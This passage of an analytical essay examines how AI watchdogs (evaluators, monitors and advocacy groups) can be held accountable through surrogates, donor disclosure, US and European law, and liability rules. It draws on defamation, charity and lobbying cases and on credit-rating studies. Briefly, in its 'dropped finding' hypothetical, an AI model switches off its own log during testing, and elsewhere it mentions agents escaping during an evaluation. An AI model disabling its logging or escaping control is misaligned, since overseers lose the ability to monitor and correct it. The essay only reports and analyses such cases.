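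This answers the complaint about elections well, because it directs attention to the harm an advocate does and the people it shuts out. It is less useful for establishing accountability. Rubenstein identifies what an NGO can do wrong but does not settle who may punish it, and argues that open debate can restrain an NGO even where no accountability mechanism exists. But an advocate working on an obscure clause that no reporter follows may not face any debate.

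### Sanctions on behalf of other people

The people with the strongest claims against a watchdog are often the least able to punish it. Dovi's *Accountability as Resistance* observes that the main sanctions on international NGOs are withdrawing money and suing, and that the people most affected by the NGOs seldom control either. Rubenstein's earlier *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007) proposes surrogate accountability as a second-best arrangement for such situations. Koenig-Archibugi explains that a third party can endorse the standard, check the conduct or impose the sanction on behalf of people too weak to do it themselves.

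In the water-treatment case, a reporter could discover that the evaluator had skipped a third of its tests, and a foundation could then end the evaluator's grant. Although the residents would not have imposed this sanction themselves, they would still get part of the benefit of accountability, because other evaluators would have a reason to finish their tests.

Koenig-Archibugi warns, however, that it is usually difficult to tell whether a surrogate acts for others or promotes its own interests and values. A rival evaluator that wanted the contract, or an AI company that wanted to discredit a critic, could pretend to act for the residents.

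Even a sincere surrogate can enforce a standard that the people it acts for reject. Dovi retells Rubenstein's example of aid workers in West Africa who had sex with refugees. Some of the women did not want NGOs to punish the men. One asked how she would feed her child and herself if she named the man and he lost his job. Rubenstein concluded that dismissing him could not easily count as accountability to her. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (2012) examines a related problem in labour-standards schemes. Consumers and activists hold managers to account on behalf of workers, but the workers sometimes do not appear to welcome the resulting policies.

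The residents of the poisoned town would presumably want evaluators to complete their safety tests, so a surrogate who enforced that standard would be enforcing what the residents want. It is harder to know what the people affected by an advocate's work would want. If a law forced a popular chatbot off the market, some of its users would be relieved and others would lose something they relied on every day, so nobody could punish the advocate on behalf of all of them.

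Watchdogs are surrogates too, since they check AI companies on the public's behalf. But according to Koenig-Archibugi, a crucial feature of surrogate accountability is that the people a surrogate acts for cannot sanction it. The public therefore needs somebody else to check the watchdogs. *Guarding the guards* describes a comparable arrangement for international organisations, in which third parties set human-rights standards, review conduct and impose sanctions. Reporters, foundations and rival watchdogs could play this role for AI watchdogs if they can find out enough to judge them, but they often can't find out who is paying the advocates.

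### Donors whom nobody can see

Public First Action, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. It is a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In the spring of 2026 its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic had given $20 million on the condition that the group not use any of it to influence federal elections.

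The group had nevertheless sent at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must disclose their donors. One had Democratic ties, another had Republican ties and the third was nonpartisan. Anthropic's gift couldn't be used for this, so Transformer reasoned that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Because the money reached the committees through the nonprofit, voters couldn't learn those donors' names. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors.

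Six people had given to the committees directly, which made their names public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is fairly common in Washington, but it can keep voters from finding out who paid for an advertisement.

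Anthropic's gift is more than three times as large as the $5.5 million in anonymous money, but it is less of a problem for accountability. Anthropic might gain from rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and a legislator who knows about the gift can take that into account when the group offers advice. Nobody can take the anonymous donors' interests into account in the same way without knowing who they are.

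Donors can have good reasons for wanting privacy. An engineer at an AI company who supports strict rules may fear for her job, and a business owner who depends on government contracts may not want officials to know that he funds their critics. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. Naming donors also makes it easy to attack them instead of answering the advocate's arguments. Transformer concedes that groups that only hold educational events or commission polls arguably have no vital need to reveal their funding.

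These reasons are strongest for small donors and people who could face retaliation, and weak for someone who supplies much of an advocate's budget and stands to profit from the bill it promotes. Legislators mainly need to know the donors' interests to judge the advice, and an advocate can disclose those without naming every donor. It could publish the share of its income that comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and have an outside accountant check the figure. This would protect the engineer's privacy without letting the investor hide his stake. It would not be enough for election spending, because the law already requires super PACs to name their donors, and passing money through a nonprofit defeats the purpose of that rule.

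Groups that want lighter rules should meet the same standard. Build American AI promotes the industry-friendly federal rules that OpenAI and the venture-capital firm a16z prefer, while Innovation Council Action supports the Trump administration's approach. Both are 501(c)(4)s that conceal their donors. When Transformer compared the groups, neither had passed money to super PACs, though Transformer expected Innovation Council Action to create one.

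Build American AI also receives money from Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future, the industry's main election committee, names all its donors, which made it more open than the safety campaigners opposing it. Even so, a voter who read its filings might misjudge which companies were involved. Brockman gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the elections. Perplexity, an AI company that is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

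### The hidden funder under both models

The invented case of the hidden funder is a worse version of the same problem. An investor with a stake in the developer's chief rival secretly supplies two thirds of the advocate's budget. The investor is the largest delegator and could cripple the advocate by withdrawing that money, but has no reason to. If the advocate is simply the investor's agent, it has done its job perfectly.

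The trustee version of delegation gives a better answer. The advocate told its other supporters that it worked for the public, and that purpose binds it whatever the investor wants. Those supporters gave the rest of the money and have grounds for complaint, but they don't know it. Even if they all found out and left, the advocate would keep most of its budget.

Under the participation model, legislators, voters, the developer and its customers could all demand an explanation from the advocate. Legislators have the most useful sanction because the advocate can't pass a law without them. They could refuse to meet the advocate again and tell their colleagues why. The developer has the strongest motive to investigate and the money to do it. It would act mainly in its own interest, but that is tolerable if it produces evidence, since legislators can check a record of payments without trusting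 the company that found it.

None of this can begin while the funder is unknown. A disclosure rule would therefore help more than a heavier penalty, although someone would still have to check that the disclosure was complete.

Exposing the investor would not prove that the law is bad, since the developer's product might really be dangerous. As Rubenstein points out about Section 1502, an advocate can be right about the policy and still have misused its power. The legislators should re-examine the bill on its merits, with evidence from people who don't depend on the investor's money.

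## What the law already reaches

AI watchdogs have no general immunity from the law. A watchdog can face a defamation suit for publishing a false accusation, or a contract suit for breaking a promise of secrecy. Most are also nonprofits, which state officials and tax authorities supervise. But each of these rules protects particular people against a particular kind of loss, and none of them covers some serious misconduct. American law matters most, because most of the leading AI companies and their watchdogs are American.

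### Defamation and the false alarm

A company that sues for defamation in an American court must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about it, that the statement did harm, and that the defendant was at fault. The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public figures have had to prove "actual malice", which a state statute quoted by the Washington Public Disclosure Commission (2025) defines as acting "with knowledge of falsity or with reckless disregard as to truth or falsity". In most states, a private plaintiff has to prove only negligence.

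In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the speaker actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself.

The invented accusation about hospital records was a false statement of fact, and the developer can point to the $30 million contract it lost. Fault would be harder to prove. A leading developer that argues about AI safety in public would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that someone at the monitor knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. Nobody checked the spreadsheet, so perhaps nobody had doubts. An email in which a staff member asked why the file carried another company's name would help prove fault, as would evidence that the monitor avoided checking because it feared the answer.

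Under the rule, a monitor that investigates, finds reason to doubt its claim and publishes anyway is easier to sue than one that never looked. The Supreme Court accepted this drawback because it feared that people would otherwise keep quiet about public matters in case they got a detail wrong.

A small developer that has stayed out of public controversy has a better chance of winning, because it only has to show that a careful monitor would have checked. But it is unlikely to recover $30 million from an organisation with four staff, unless that organisation has generous insurance.

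Opinions are safer than factual claims. A company that gets a D+ for existential safety can't sue over the grade, although it might sue if the grader invented a fact to justify it. Accusations of bias can also count as opinion. The Washington commission, which applies the actual-malice standard in election cases, dismissed a complaint about a social-media post on a conflict of interest. Its staff reasoned that whether a conflict existed and whether someone had adequately declared it were both open to interpretation.

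### Suing over how a critic gathered its data

X Corp., formerly Twitter, tried to avoid these difficulties. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and disinformation online, over how CCDH had collected its data. X complained at length that CCDH's reports were misleading, but it did not allege defamation.

For a report published that February, CCDH had used a scraping tool, which copies material from a website automatically, to collect 9,615 public tweets from ten accounts that the company had restored after earlier bans. CCDH estimated that those accounts would generate up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X alleged that CCDH had also borrowed a Dutch foundation's password to get into Brandwatch, a service that analyses X's data for paying customers.

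X argued that scraping broke the terms of service CCDH had accepted in 2019, and that using the password violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. It also accused CCDH of interfering with Brandwatch's contract with X and of inducing Brandwatch to break it. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all four claims in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* in March 2024. In his order, reproduced on FindLaw, he described the case as one "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

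Breyer dismissed the federal hacking claim under ordinary rules and struck the other three under a California statute that targets strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which people bring to punish or silence critics. Under the statute, a defendant first has to show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The judge then strikes the claim early unless the plaintiff shows a reasonable probability of winning. Breyer held that gathering data for a report is protected activity at the first step, even if the method was improper; whether the method was unlawful matters only at the second step.

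X failed at the second step mainly because of its damages. Its lawyers conceded that the complaint alleged no loss from the scraping of tweets alone. X lost money because advertisers reacted to CCDH's reports. Contract damages cover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract, and CCDH could not have foreseen in 2019 that Elon Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts. The First Amendment was also an obstacle, because it prevents plaintiffs from using another legal claim to seek damages for harm to their reputation without meeting the stricter tests for defamation. The same rule had applied when the grocery chain Food Lion sued the television network ABC over a secret investigation of its food handling.

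The hacking claim failed because the statute covers technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X could show only the cost of investigating access to another company's servers. The claim over Brandwatch's contract failed because any lapse in Brandwatch's security came before CCDH gained access, so CCDH hadn't caused it.

EFF, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in court, sees the suit as an attempt to make a critic liable for the public controversy over X's moderation. That seems right, but the ruling gives critics only limited protection. Goldman calls the ruling highly technical in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, and Breyer never decided whether CCDH was entitled to scrape the site. A company with a different kind of loss could win. Breyer contrasted the suit with a case against activists who had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood's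 staff. The jury in that case awarded the organisation money for security, and the appeal court upheld the award because Planned Parenthood would probably have needed the security even if nobody had published the recordings.

X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned a "garden-variety" contract and tort case into a free-speech case (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, heard the argument on 30 September 2026. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of X. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits X had sued could be liable for publishing true information.

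By Breyer's reasoning, a developer seeking compensation for bad publicity caused by an AI monitor has to prove that the publicity was false. The monitor may still have to pay for a long case. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* in October 2025, the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies a motion under California's statute to strike a claim (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). A monitor that loses its motion will now usually have to defend the rest of the case before it can appeal.

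### Broken promises and the leak

Courts enforce promises of confidentiality much more readily. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. His employer fired him the same day. Because the story was true, he could not have won a defamation case, but the Supreme Court allowed him to sue over the broken promise.

An evaluator who works inside an AI company will normally have signed a confidentiality agreement. To win a claim over the leak, the developer would have to prove that the agreement existed, that the developer kept its own side, that the evaluator broke the agreement, and that a loss resulted. Foreseeability, which defeated X, would not be a major obstacle, because anyone who promises to keep an unreleased model's design secret knows roughly what a rival could do with it.

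The design is probably also a trade secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect the information, and that someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. A court can forbid further use and award damages, which may include what the rival gained by saving a year of research. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate theft. The Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation, but that protection doesn't cover this evaluator, who gave the design to a friend and had no violation to report.

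The evaluator's organisation may also be liable if it signed the agreement. If only the evaluator signed, the organisation could argue that an employee doing a favour for a friend is not acting on its behalf.

The rival has far more money than either, but it is harder to sue successfully because the developer would need evidence that the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the design was stolen. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A message from the evaluator to the rival with the design attached would give the developer a much better case.

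### Careless testing and the false reassurance

Accountants, like evaluators, have long written reports that strangers rely on. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. Ultramares lent the importer money in reliance on that certification and later sued the accountants. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo did not want to expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he left room for a fraud claim, because certifying something as a known fact without real knowledge of it is worse than making a mistake.

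Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, is somewhat more generous to people outside the contract, and many states now follow it. It applies to someone who supplies false information to guide other people's business decisions, either in the course of business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. The claimant must show that the supplier did not take reasonable care, and that the claimant justifiably relied on the information and suffered a financial loss as a result. The claimant must also belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or knew that the recipient meant to guide.

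A water company that bought the agent because of the evaluator's report might meet these conditions, if the evaluator knew the developer would show the report to buyers. The company could then claim the cost of replacing the system. In its defence, an evaluator that had worked unpaid, as METR did on OpenAI's escaped agents, might argue that it had no financial interest in the work. The evaluator would also be much safer if it had disclosed that some tests had not been run, because a buyer could hardly claim to have relied on them. SecureBio's honest disclosure that it had been short of time was also sensible legal protection.

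The 40 residents who fell ill suffered physical injury, which the law generally treats more seriously than the financial loss covered by section 552. In 1969 a Californian appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because she had bought them relying on the magazine's seal of approval. The residents never relied on the evaluator in that way. But under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who undertakes a service for one party, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect others, can be liable for physical harm to them. The residents would have to show that the evaluator was careless. They would also have to show either that its carelessness increased the danger, that it had taken over a safety duty owed to them, or that the harm came from the water company's or developer's reliance on it.

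A court might well accept this argument, though an evaluator would reply that it only measured the agent and that others decided to install it. The residents would also need to prove that the skipped tests would have exposed the dosing fault, which could be difficult if the developer had since changed the agent.

The plaintiffs would first need to learn that the evaluator existed. Their lawyers would probably sue the water company and the developer, which have more money, and might discover the missing tests in the documents those companies had to hand over. This forced disclosure is an advantage of litigation over other ways of holding a watchdog accountable, but it depends on somebody being injured badly enough to sue.

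### Charity law and who may enforce it

A nonprofit has to use its charitable assets for its charitable purposes. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta oversees this, as Fortune noted when former OpenAI employees asked him to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, so it was subject to the same law as many of its critics. Bonta's staff investigated for about a year and a half. They then secured concessions, including safeguards for the charitable assets and a commitment to put safety first, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A charity regulator can therefore obtain changes that a damages award would not.

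California also restricts self-dealing. Section 5233 of its Corporations Code covers transactions in which a charity's director has a financial interest, and it gives the attorney general a role in reviewing or challenging them. Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026) reports that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI raised the section in a letter about OpenAI's ties to the chipmaker Cerebras. Section 5233 could also apply to an evaluator whose director hired his own consulting firm.

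Outsiders can complain about a charity, but they usually cannot make the attorney general act. Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office to join the suit. The office declined. When Musk's side asked again, an official replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk lost the suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, and he planned to appeal, according to O'Dwyer's *OpenAI Scores Legal Victory Over Musk* (2026). Since even a donor with that much money at stake can lose by missing a deadline, someone who gave an advocacy group $50 is unlikely to sue.

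Tax law also bars a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code from supporting or opposing candidates, and it limits how much the charity may lobby. Under one optional formula, a charity that spends $3 million a year on its work can spend about $300,000 of that on lobbying. A group that wants to lobby more can register as a 501(c)(4), but its donors generally get no tax deduction. A charity also may not operate for the benefit of private interests, and the Internal Revenue Service can withdraw its tax exemption if it does. But the agency decides which complaints to pursue, and confidentiality rules prevent it from telling the complainant much about the result.

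### Disclosure law and the hidden funder

This charity law fits the hidden funder's case poorly. The investor who secretly paid for most of the advocate's work is not one of its directors, and a campaign for a law is not a transaction between the charity and the investor. The tax authorities might conclude that the advocate served a private interest, but the advocate could reply that the proposed law would protect the public no matter who paid for the campaign. An attorney general might be more interested in donors who were deceived about the purpose of their gifts, particularly if the advocate had advertised itself as free of industry money.

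The developer might want to sue the investor and the advocate for conspiring against it. The Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railway companies had secretly campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry and made the campaign look like the work of independent groups. The Court held that this did not violate antitrust law, because people have a right to petition the government even when they want to damage a competitor. The Court disapproved of the deception but did not think the deception changed the result.

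Lobbying law addresses the problem more directly. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbying organisation must name any outside organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan or direct it. An investor who only gives money need not be named. The hypothetical campaign concerns a state law, so state rules, which vary, would apply.

In July 2025, OpenAI filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) with California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign laws. CANI had supported a bill that could have hindered OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI, which suspected that Musk was secretly behind the group, had already tried to subpoena it. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, alleged multiple violations of the Political Reform Act and asked for an immediate investigation,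 according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported O'Leary as saying that OpenAI wanted to know whether the backers of such groups held stakes in its competitors. The question was fair, but the published evidence was poor. One reason for suspecting Musk was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The groups that OpenAI pursued denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

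A complaint of this kind gives the complainant little control. The FPPC's enforcement staff decide whether to investigate, and they may end a case by finding no violation, sending an advisory or warning letter, or prosecuting. In 2025 they resolved 1,268 cases, including 93 by settlement and 3 by default, according to the FPPC's *2025 Annual Report*. Fines totaled $543,539, an average of less than $6,000 per settlement or default. That June, the staff took no action on an anonymous complaint that a welfare-rights coalition had failed to report its lobbying accurately (FPPC, *No Action Closure Letter*, 2025). The staff do not always explain their decisions. CalMatters (2022) noted that their letter rejecting a complaint about a network of campaign committees gave little reason and left it unclear whether the commission approved of the arrangement.

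Even so, a complaint can affect a campaign before anyone rules on it. In February 2026 OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate Alexander Oldham, a Californian who had proposed two ballot measures to create state bodies that would oversee AI companies. His stepsister worked at Anthropic. Oldham said this was a coincidence, and Anthropic opposed the measures. He withdrew them, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). Oldham had no campaign organisation, so the measures probably had little chance. But a company could also make a more serious advocate withdraw, even one that had broken no rule, because the advocate could not afford to answer the complaint.

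In the hypothetical case, an FPPC-style investigation would succeed only if the advocate had omitted something the law required it to report. If the state required the advocate to report its lobbying spending but not who supplied the money, a full and honest filing could leave out the investor's name.

### The dropped finding

It is hardest to find anyone with a legal claim against the evaluator that removed a true result from its report. The company wanted the result removed, and the remaining sentences are true, so they defame nobody. A true statement can still be legally misleading if it omits something important, but normally only someone who relied on the report and lost money or was injured could sue. There may be no such person until the model switches off its log in a real deployment and causes harm.

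If a foundation's grant agreement required the evaluator to publish all significant results, the foundation might have a claim and could ask for its money back. An attorney general could in theory object that the charity had abandoned its purpose, but courts give directors wide discretion over how to pursue it, and this director could say that the finding was a fluke that appeared in 3 of 100 trials. The claim would be stronger if the evaluator had submitted the report to a government body under a law that required complete results.

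### Britain and the European Union

Some of these outcomes would be different in England. A defendant there who relies on truth as a defence to defamation has to prove it, whereas an American plaintiff suing over a public matter generally has to prove falsity. A company suing in England must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss, and a cancelled $30 million contract would meet that test. The Defamation Act 2013 protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. The monitor would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable because it hadn't checked the spreadsheet, so it would probably lose in England, though it might win in California.

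English judges are roughly as cautious as Cardozo was about holding auditors liable for financial losses caused by careless audits. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts to buy shares.

The European Union has stricter rules on hidden funders, at least for groups that lobby its own institutions. Nonprofits on the EU's Transparency Register must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. A registered group would therefore have to name an investor who paid for two thirds of its work. The main penalty for breaking the rule is removal from the register and loss of the access that registration provides.

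### Where the gaps lie

The position under American law is roughly as follows.

| Case | Who could act | What they must prove | What usually stops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The developer | A false statement, harm and fault, which for a public figure means knowledge or serious doubt | Honest carelessness protects the monitor, which could not pay $30 million anyway |
| False reassurance | The residents, for illness; the water company, for financial loss | Carelessness, a duty to the claimant, and that the missing tests would have mattered | The residents do not know about the evaluator, and its duty to them is uncertain |
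| Hidden funder | Lobbying regulators, the attorney general, tax authorities | A missing or false filing, or misuse of charitable money | The law may not require the funder's name, and outsiders cannot force an investigation |
| Dropped finding | Possibly a foundation | Breach of a written condition on its grant | No false sentence, no obvious loss, and two parties who both want silence |
| Leak | The developer, and prosecutors | A valuable secret, reasonable protection, and wrongful disclosure | Little, once the developer discovers the leak, though the rival's knowledge is hard to prove |

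The law is strongest where a watchdog has harmed an AI company by breaking a promise to it. It is weaker where a watchdog has misled the public, and weakest where it has misled the public to please the company. This is partly deliberate, because judges and legislators wanted to protect criticism and lobbying. But an evaluator that hides results from the public escapes liability mainly because private law depends on an injured person bringing a claim, not because anyone meant to protect it.

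### The case for the courts

Supporters of legal accountability can fairly argue that courts, unlike donors, reporters and rival watchdogs, give the accused a proper hearing and can make a wrongdoer compensate the victim. In the water-treatment case, ending a foundation's grant to the evaluator would not pay the victims' medical bills.

A hearing can also clear a watchdog. In *Hines v. Stamos*, activists accused Stanford University and researchers who had tracked election misinformation of conspiring with the government to censor people online. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents. In November 2026, a federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that Jill Hines, the plaintiff who appealed, could not trace her injury to the defendants. It noted that the document search had revealed no communication about her between the researchers' project and Facebook. In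 *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, from Agents of Influence, one of the researchers describes more than three years of litigation and millions of dollars in legal fees. The researchers got a reasoned public finding that donors and newspapers could not have given them, but only because somebody could keep paying for their defense.

Courts can hold hearings and award compensation, and so can arbitrators if both sides have agreed to it in a contract. The residents and the hospital developer never signed a contract with a watchdog, so they would need a court. They would also need a defendant with money or insurance, and a small nonprofit may have neither.

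Much misconduct would still never reach a judge, because people let down by a watchdog they trusted would usually have no grounds to sue. An evaluator can choose easy tests, or soften a conclusion to please a friend at the company. A monitor can leave a disproved opinion on its website for years. An advocate can take money from a company's rival and still file every form the law requires.

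## What greater legal liability would do

One response to these gaps is to make watchdogs easier to sue. Legislators could give people injured by an AI system a clear right to sue any evaluator that carelessly cleared it. Helping a well-known developer sue for defamation would be harder, because the actual-malice rule rests on the First Amendment, and only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could relax it.

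### Deterrence, care and compensation

The main argument for such changes is that people take more care when they have to pay for their mistakes. The monitor that accused a developer of training on hospital records could have called the company named in the spreadsheet. It had little reason to, since a scoop brings attention and donations, and American law often excuses an honest mistake. A serious risk of damages would have given it a reason to call, and might have deterred it from publishing at all.

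Greater liability would also compensate more victims. An advocate that wants AI developers to pay for the harm their systems cause can hardly object in principle to paying for the harm it causes itself.

Both benefits shrink when the watchdog is small. A monitor with $500,000 in the bank would probably close whether a court awarded $1 million or $30 million against it. The larger award would deter it no more than the smaller, and the developer would collect the same $500,000 either way. Liability insurance would help the victims if insurers are willing to sell it.

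### When a watchdog publishes

The main argument against more liability is that it silences true accusations along with false ones. A small model shows how many. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, given what the watchdog knows. If the accusation is true, publishing it brings a gain *g* in influence and donations. If it is false, the watchdog loses standing worth *l* and also bears an expected liability *L*, which is the sum it might have to pay multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Silence brings nothing. The expected value of publishing is *pg* − (1 − *p*)(*l* + *L*), so the watchdog publishes when

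*p* > (*l* + *L*) / (*g* + *l* + *L*).

Suppose *g* and *l* are both 1. With no liability, the threshold is 0.5, and the watchdog publishes any accusation that is more likely true than not. When *L* is 8, the threshold is 0.9, so the watchdog holds back an accusation with an 85% chance of being true.

The table shows what happens to 100 possible accusations whose chances of being true are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

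| Expected liability *L* | Threshold | Accusations published | False ones published | True ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25 | 3.1 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 | 40.5 |

Raising the liability from 0 to 2 prevents about 9 false accusations and silences about 16 true ones. Raising it from 2 to 8 prevents fewer than 3 more false accusations and silences another 12 true ones. The first increase therefore prevents many more false accusations for each true one it silences than the second does.

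That could still be worthwhile if false accusations do enormous damage. But a watchdog that pays for the harm of a false accusation receives only a small part of the benefit of a true one, most of which goes to people such as the patients whose records a company misused. If a false accusation does 8 units of harm to a developer and a true one brings the public 8 units of benefit, the public would want the watchdog to publish once the accusation has a 0.5 chance of being true, but a watchdog liable for the full harm would wait until that chance reached 0.9.

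The model understates one benefit of liability because it takes *p* as fixed, when a watchdog can often investigate. Suppose an accusation has an 80% chance of being true and a check would settle whether it is. Without liability, publishing unchecked is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, while checking first is worth 0.8 minus the cost of the check. The watchdog will therefore spend at most 0.2 on checking. When *L* is 8, publishing unchecked has a negative value, so the watchdog will spend up to 0.8. Liability does the most good in cases like this, such as the hospital accusation, which a telephone call might have disproved. It does no good when the only proof is inside the company and an outsider can't obtain it, because the watchdog then just stays silent.

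Legal fees are worse than damages in this respect, because a watchdog has to defend true accusations as well as false ones. If every accusation costs *d* to defend, the threshold becomes (*l* + *L* + *d*) / (*g* + *l* + *L*). Even with no liability, fees of 0.5 raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Fees of 1 raise it to 1, and the watchdog won't publish even what it knows to be true. Damages for false accusations alone never have that effect in the model, however large they are. A rich company can impose legal fees on a poor critic without winning, so unequal resources matter a lot to this debate.

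### Liability for false reassurance

Liability for wrongly clearing a system, by contrast, encourages warnings. Suppose an evaluator must call a system either dangerous or safe, gaining 1 for a correct verdict and losing 1 for an incorrect one. Without liability, it warns when the chance of danger is above one half. If a false reassurance also carries a liability of 8, that threshold falls to one sixth. If only a false alarm carries the liability instead, the threshold rises to five sixths.

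Lowering the threshold may be sensible when the system controls a town's drinking water, because few residents would want an evaluator to approve an agent with a 40% chance of poisoning them.

Equal liabilities for both errors would restore the balance if the evaluator had to choose, but most evaluators can decline to give a verdict. With a liability of 8 for either error, this evaluator would warn only when the chance of danger was above 0.9, approve only when it was below 0.1, and call everything in between inconclusive. A board committee deciding whether to release a model would learn very little from an inconclusive result.

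### Credit-rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress has already tried something similar in finance. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and before the 2008 crisis they gave top grades to mortgage investments that then collapsed. Courts had usually treated ratings as opinions, so a plaintiff had to prove actual malice. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 let certain investors' suits proceed on evidence that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. The developer in the false-alarm case would want a change close to this, since under *St. Amant* a failure to investigate isn't enough to prove actual malice. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to penalise agencies.

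*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act. It uses 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012, excludes financial companies, and adjusts for the borrowers' size, debts, profits and risk. It argues that the new penalties were one-sided, since an investor may sue over a high rating for a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives.

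Their results fit the prediction that agencies would protect themselves by warning too often. After the Act, the odds that a bond received a speculative (below investment grade) rating were 1.19 times as high as before for comparable borrowers. The odds of a false warning, which they defined as a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.023% to 0.654%, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.461% to 1.248%.

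The effect was much larger in industries where Fitch, a rival of Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rates few companies, which is where the two agencies guard their reputations most closely. The odds of a false warning rose 8.21-fold in those industries, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere.

The study has two relevant weaknesses. The first is that the unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% as companies recovered from the recession, so the reported rise depends on how well the adjustment captured that recovery. Dimitrov and colleagues tested this by adding economic variables and by repeating part of the analysis around the 2001 recession, and still concluded that the Act was responsible. The second weakness, the definition of a false warning, is harder to defend. A speculative rating isn't a forecast of default within a year, and because defaults are rare, nearly every speculative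 rating counts as false. The results also held with a two-year window, but most risky companies survive that long too.

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached a very different conclusion using ratings from 2004 to 2013. He tested how well the agencies ranked companies by risk, how stable their ratings were and how early they anticipated defaults, as well as how often they were wrong. Nearly every test showed that ratings were as good as before the crisis or better. Lenders did rely on them less, but deHaan attributes this to the disgrace of the agencies' mortgage ratings. In support, he found that lenders' use of Fitch's ratings fell less than their use of its rivals', and Fitch had a smaller part in the disaster.

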